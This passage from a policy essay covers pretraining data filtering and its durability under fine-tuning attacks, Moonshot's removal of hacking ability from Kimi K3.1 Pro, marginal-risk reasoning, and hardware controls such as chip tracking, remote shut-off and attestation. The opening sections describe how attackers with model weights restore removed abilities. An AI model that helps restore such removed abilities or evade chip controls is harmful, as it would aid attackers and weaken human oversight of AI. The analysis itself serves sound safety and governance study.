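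The study also seems to contradict O'Brien's results on filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training text by about half, yet the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model without that cut. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI halved the datasets rather than removing them, and a model trained on half the papers on a subject will still encounter most of the important facts. Wallace and colleagues also did not try restoring the missing documents, which they admit might have raised the scores further.

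### Newer results

Other researchers have since found that the effects of filtering last. O'Brien notes that Anthropic reached similar conclusions by a different method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that in Rathi and Radford's models, which had up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as the models got larger. This is encouraging, but it concerns what a model learns from its training, so O'Brien could still be right to fear that larger models will reason better about what an attacker shows them.

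The strongest new result comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which combined filtering with active suppression. Between ordinary training steps, the researchers adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject, using medical papers as a harmless stand-in. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text the researchers wanted to keep, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

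Suppression should work best where dangerous text is scarce. Twenty times the computing used in O'Brien's attack would still cost less than $3,000, but twenty times the text would be about 490,000 documents. That many would be easy to find for medicine and perhaps impossible for a narrow and secret subject. An attacker could reuse the same documents many times, though usually with diminishing returns.

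Developers also filter the training data of models that design proteins and genomes. The training data of Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. According to the protein study, it is an open question whether the findings on language models apply to protein and genome models.

All of these studies face the problem of how to test a model against realistic tampering, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) lists among the field's unsolved problems. If a research team fails to restore an ability, a better-funded team with a different method may still succeed, and it can keep trying for as long as copies exist.

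### Taking the hacking out of a coding model

Biology is fairly easy to filter out of training data because few customers need a model that knows how to enhance a virus. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter, since most of it is also useful to ordinary programmers. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. It released the weights in early November.

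On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it still beat its predecessor, and nobody outside the company had verified the results. The model's failures doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker with a private copy can try again. If each attempt at every task had an independent 81% chance of success, two attempts would be enough to make up the difference:

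**1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%**

Real tasks vary in difficulty, and a model may fail the hardest ones every time, so the true gain from a second attempt would be smaller. Repeated failures are also riskier for an attacker on a live network, where defenders may notice them, than on the attacker's own copy of the software.

ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, gives scores for other models too.

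| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | Not given | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | Not given | 42.4 |
| Moonshot's internal test | 81.0 | 57.1 | 85.7 | Not given |

Even after the removal, K3.1 Pro scored well above GLM-5.3, which American government testers had recently judged the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. One reason may be that Moonshot started filtering late. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filter could limit what the model learned after K3, but the knowledge already in K3's weights would remain.

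The other reason is harder to fix. Most of the failures in the gpt-oss study came from poor persistence and planning, which developers work hard to improve for ordinary customers. A model that gets better at long programming jobs will probably get better at long cyberattacks too, even if its developer removes every document about hacking from the training data.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk a release adds to what people can already do without it:

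**Marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it**

If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another one deprives ordinary users and barely hinders attackers. OpenAI relied partly on this argument to justify releasing gpt-oss. Its comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, because Wallace's team did not give those models the same adversarial training, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

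If a developer measures an open model's added risk against a baseline that includes closed models, it can justify publishing anything weaker than the best hosted service. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the limit rises whenever an American company improves its own model. Comparing scores also leaves out the risk added by an open model with the same abilities as a hosted one, because a provider can close an attacker's account or withdraw a hosted model but can't recall published weights.

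The larger weakness is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that an ability becomes unacceptable at 100 on some scale, open models stand at 50, and every developer publishes only models that are at most 5% better than the best one already available. After fifteen releases:

**50 × 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 104**

Every developer can truthfully say that its own release added little risk, even though the releases together have passed the limit. Wallace's team warned about this in 2025 and said that developers should also consider absolute risk.

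Open models' cyber skills have since risen quickly. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in the joint test by CAISI and its British counterpart. On average, it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Three months later, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored lower on the company's internal test than a public DeepSeek model.

An absolute limit would prevent this gradual rise only if every capable developer observed it. A developer that stops alone loses its users to the next open model, which attackers can also download.

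## Proposals to track, inspect, disable or attack AI computing

If a safety limit works only when every developer follows it, someone has to check that they do. Most proposals for checking start with hardware, because chips are easier to find and count than files. Many of these proposals have not been implemented, and most target large training runs. They would be much less effective against someone who has downloaded a model and runs it on two servers.

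Ansari sorted twenty such mechanisms into four levels of readiness: "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". The ratings are based on a review of published designs, so they reflect how far engineering has progressed but provide little evidence of how well a mechanism would withstand a determined opponent.

### Knowing where the chips are

A registry would give every advanced chip an identity and record its owner and location from the factory to the scrapyard. Ansari rates it as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no basic research. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, which helps. Keeping the record accurate after the sale is harder, because an owner can report a chip as scrapped and then sell it. Inspections do not fully solve this problem. In the $2.5 billion server case, American prosecutors allege that the smugglers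 used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

A chip that can identify itself is harder to fake. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, while the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

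**Greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

**300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km**

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km, the farthest light could travel and return in that time, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. The chip is probably much closer than 1,500 km, because light moves about a third slower in optical fibre, cables take detours, and signing takes time. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove any, so only a fast answer is good evidence of where a chip is. The check is also weak near borders. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a server there would need an answer in less than a millisecond to rule out a chip in China.

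Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. To cheat it, a smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip and put it in a computer near the server, which is difficult, but a state might be able to do it.

Nvidia already offers something similar, called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program that sends readings from their chips to Nvidia's cloud, and the system estimates each chip's location partly from network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The tool was voluntary at first, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted it would do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that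 mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a company that refuses. For comparison, CNAS's middle estimate is that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The software supports three generations of chips, but only the two newest can prove their identity cryptographically, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 and H200, which appear in several of the smuggling prosecutions, belong to the oldest generation.

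### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act had not become law by then, but it is likely to, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

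Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which Eastland's sources say has changed little. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a way to verify that an exported AI chip has not been diverted. The department could choose location signals or settle for "periodic on-site audits or inventories". A later provision allows up to two years to study stronger mechanisms and two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, those mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030.

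Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, objects that periodic audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors come. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for the same reason. A more useful provision would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, because otherwise a smuggler could switch the tracker off.

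The chip industry's main objection was that tracking might not work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass and has no written record of the exchange. But Nvidia has since made its own tracker compulsory for some customers, which makes the industry's objection hard to sustain, at least for identifying which country a chip is in.

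Privacy depends on what the tracker sends. A signed reply to a location check reveals little more than a chip's rough position. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how busy the chips are and how much power they draw. A competitor could use that data to infer that a company had started a large training run. A law could require only the signed reply.

Chips already abroad are a bigger problem. The committee's text applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it does not cover a server already running in Shenzhen that stays there. An owner could install tracking software on an older chip, but one who bought it from smugglers presumably will not.

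Even a perfect tracker would show only where a chip is, not who is renting it from another country or which model it is running. Two servers in Germany with a copy of Kimi K3 would therefore pass every check.

### Switching chips off from a distance

Some designs would let an authority disable chips after sale by requiring a digitally signed licence that expires after a set time or amount of use. The authority would renew the licence only for approved owners. In a RAND design, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. Intel already uses a similar commercial model, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

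The difficulty is stopping an owner from removing the lock. A design by a researcher named Petrie would scatter up to 10,000 small locks across the chip, each guarding a circuit the chip needs and each checking the licence for itself. They would take up surprisingly little of an H100:

**10,000 locks × 40,000 transistors ÷ 80 billion transistors = 0.5%**

Ansari rates remote shut-off as needing research, and cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread. If the work began in January 2027, the new chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By mid-2032, even if the compute needed for a given ability fell only 3-fold a year, it would be about 420 times lower than at the start:

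**3⁵·⁵ ≈ 420**

An off-switch would therefore come much too late to restrict what today's models can do, though it might still restrict the frontier models of the 2030s.

In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips have no kill switch and should not be required to have one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia had sales to protect, since Chinese regulators had just summoned it over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, but the security objection is still a good one. Anyone who stole the signing key or found a flaw in the mechanism could threaten to shut down every hospital and bank that relied on the chips. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for investigators, and a researcher soon found a way to use the encryption while blocking that access.

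A shut-off switch comes closest of the chip-level proposals to reaching a private copy of a published model. It could disable any new chip, including the sixteen in two servers running such a copy, but the authority would first have to identify those chips. If police traced an attack to a server in a cooperative country, they could have someone unplug it. The switch would be most useful when the server was in a country that refused to help, but an owner there would also be most likely to use older or Chinese chips without it.

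A related proposal is designed not to affect small users. It would let chips exchange data quickly within an approved group but slow their connections to chips outside it, so that nobody could combine many small groups into a cluster for frontier training. Ansari calls this speculative and notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than Kimi K3, so the limit might still slow the largest projects for some years.

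### Weights that run only on approved chips

A developer can also encrypt the weights and release the key only to hardware that proves what software it is running, which is called attestation. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, then signs a report of what it has loaded. The developer's server checks the report and, if everything matches, sends the key that decrypts the model into a protected part of the chip. Someone who copied the encrypted file from a disk could not read the weights without that key.

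Nvidia's H100 already has the basic parts. Ansari thinks a version that governments could rely on still needs research, partly because similar protections on Intel's processors have failed repeatedly. Researchers have extracted secrets from those processors by measuring side effects of a computation or by disturbing the voltage. Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, like an IAEA seal, because no chip can indefinitely resist a state that has physical access to it.

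Attestation could make a closed model much harder to steal, but it would not restrict published weights, which are unencrypted and need no key. To restrict those, a government would need chips that run only files it has approved, because a list of banned models would miss altered copies. Every student who fine-tuned a small model would then need permission to run it.

### Declaring and inspecting data centres

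Under a treaty modelled on nuclear safeguards, each state would declare its large data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would visit to check the chips against the declaration, much as the IAEA checks a stock of uranium, and would search for undeclared sites using satellite images, heat readings and electricity records. Ansari rates site visits as currently deployable. They require no new technology, but the owner's government must agree to them.

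Finding out what the servers are doing is harder. Software that looks at power use, network traffic and similar signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the owners were not trying to hide anything. Nobody has tested it systematically against an owner who disguises the work. Even 95% would cause trouble for inspectors. Suppose that a country runs 1,000 large computing jobs, ten of which are secret training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds:

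**10 × 0.95 ≈ 10 secret runs found**

**990 × 0.05 ≈ 50 false alarms**

Five out of six alarms would be false, and each would lead to an argument over whether inspectors could look inside a company's or an army's computers.

Another method would have developers prove what they trained. The chips would save a snapshot of the weights at intervals and record a digital fingerprint of each one. Inspectors would pick a stretch of the run at random and repeat it on machines that both sides trust, to check whether one snapshot leads to the next. This could confirm a declared run without repeating all of it, but it could not rule out another run on chips that kept no records, so inspectors would still need a nearly complete count of chips. Ansari rates the method as needing research, along with most of the other methods a treaty would rely on, apart from visits and electricity records.

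Monitoring under a treaty of this kind would not detect two servers. Two servers with a total of sixteen H200s draw roughly 20 kilowatts, about as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars and less than a thousandth of the power that a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs.

Governments could also cooperate to intercept chips on the way to a buyer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states report suspicious chip shipments to their allies. A similar report led to the search of the *BBC China* in an Italian port. Analysts can already use trade statistics to spot countries that import far more servers than their industry seems to need. Interception should work best against large shipments, such as the $500 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks. It would probably do less to stop a gang that needs only two servers, because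 they would fit in a van and the gang could buy or rent them legally in most countries.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not agreed to inspect or limit any computing. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump told reporters the United States would not slow down and that, while it was ahead, he was "not looking to open it up" to China. An inspection agreement would require him to let inspectors see at least some of what he wants to keep closed.

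Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its limits on renting chips abroad. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that China's summary of the meeting did not mention chips.

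The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific result, an understanding that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). It goes further than a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it has no means of verification, and an outsider could hardly tell from the outcome whether a person had made the decision or just approved what a machine proposed.

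The US-China incident channel could help if AI agents from one country broke into the other's systems, because the first government could explain that it had not ordered an attack. Its details were still unsettled before the summit. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the agreement would define an "incident" and who would answer at each end. In the same report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *United Daily News*' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

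So far these talks concern how states use AI and avoid misunderstandings. They do not address criminals who have a published model, though the two governments could one day use the channel to warn each other about such criminals.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rival states will restrain each other even without a treaty. If one state came close to superintelligence, others would fear that it would lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. They would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps first with a cyberattack that quietly spoils a training run and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would attempt such a project. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

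The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A state that starts a nuclear war risks destruction, while a state whose AI project fails loses some data centres and time. Suppose that a state values success at G and being sabotaged at a loss of C, and that its rivals would detect and stop the project with probability q. It gains on average from trying unless:

**q > G ÷ (G + C)**

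If the gain from success equals the loss from sabotage, rivals need only a 50% chance of stopping the project to deter it. If the gain is ten times the loss, they need a 91% chance. A leader who believes that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance would expect a very large gain, so the threat is least likely to deter the person it is meant for. The rivals could still carry out the threat and stop the project by force, but that is much more dangerous than deterrence.

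Rivals also have to notice the project in time. They can see a large data centre, but not whether the researchers inside have found a better algorithm. Spies may find out, but probably late and incompletely. Hendrycks and colleagues propose more openness about data centres, which both sides might accept rather than guess. This openness would require much of the same access as an inspection treaty.

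A misjudged attack could start a war. Under the proposal, states would agree in advance what would provoke which response, and would build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Cyberattacks might also do damage without starting a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, had destroyed around a thousand Iranian centrifuges by 2010. But Iran kept enriching uranium, and after its nuclear sites were bombed in 2025, inspectors lost track of the uranium they had been monitoring. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor led Iraq to expand a secret nuclear programme. It seems that sabotage can delay a project but makes the next one harder to detect.

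A developer can prepare for an attack by spreading the work over many sites, moving some of it underground, and storing copies of the partly trained weights elsewhere. A strike would then destroy chips but leave most of the training intact. However, slower links between sites slow training, and more sites mean more people who might leak information. Replacing tens of thousands of chips also takes a long time. A frontier project is therefore still a fairly large target for now, but this advantage for an attacker will shrink as developers get better at training across distant sites.

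None of these proposals applies to a model that is already public. An attack on Moonshot's data centres could delay its next model but would not affect downloaded copies of Kimi K3.

### Hardware rules in place of limits on open weights

Some people who want open models to remain legal prefer hardware governance to limits on publication. They argue that limits on publication hurt researchers and defenders and cannot undo a release. A government that monitors the few clusters able to train a frontier model can leave everyone else free to download, study and change published models.

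| Proposal | Maturity in late 2026 | Large training run or mass service | Published weights on two servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term | Finds missing chips | At most, a lead for investigators |
| Location check | In limited commercial use | Finds diverted chips | Shows the place, not the model |
| Remote shut-off | Needs research | Could stop it | Only new chips that someone has identified |
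| Attested hardware | Parts on sale, strong version needs research | Protects closed weights | No |
| Data-centre inspection | Visits possible now, checks on use need research | Yes, if states agree | No |
| Shared interdiction of chips | Existing customs powers, little coordination | Delays it | No |
| Threatened sabotage | States have the means, untested on AI | Might deter or delay it | No |

The argument is strong for harms that need a data centre, and hardware rules can also limit who can train and publish the next frontier model. But governments or developers must still decide whether a model should be published when one copy on a few servers is enough for serious harm, as it might be if the model can help with a biological attack. Extending hardware rules to systems that small would probably restrict ordinary researchers more than banning publication of the few most dangerous models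 would.

Hardware rules also give power to the countries that control the chips. If Washington could switch off processors in Brazil or Indonesia, it could use the threat in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote shut-off and therefore rates the idea as politically speculative. The United States has already used chip sales as a bargaining tool, when it licensed the H20 in return for a share of the revenue. Countries that fear such pressure have good reason to buy Huawei's chips once they are good enough, which would weaken the controls for every purpose.

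One suggested remedy is to share the keys among several governments. If all of them must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's computing when signatures are needed to renew licences, or protect a violator when signatures are needed to disable a chip. A majority vote avoids both problems, but countries outside the group would still depend on the group for their computing. Nobody has yet designed such a system in detail.
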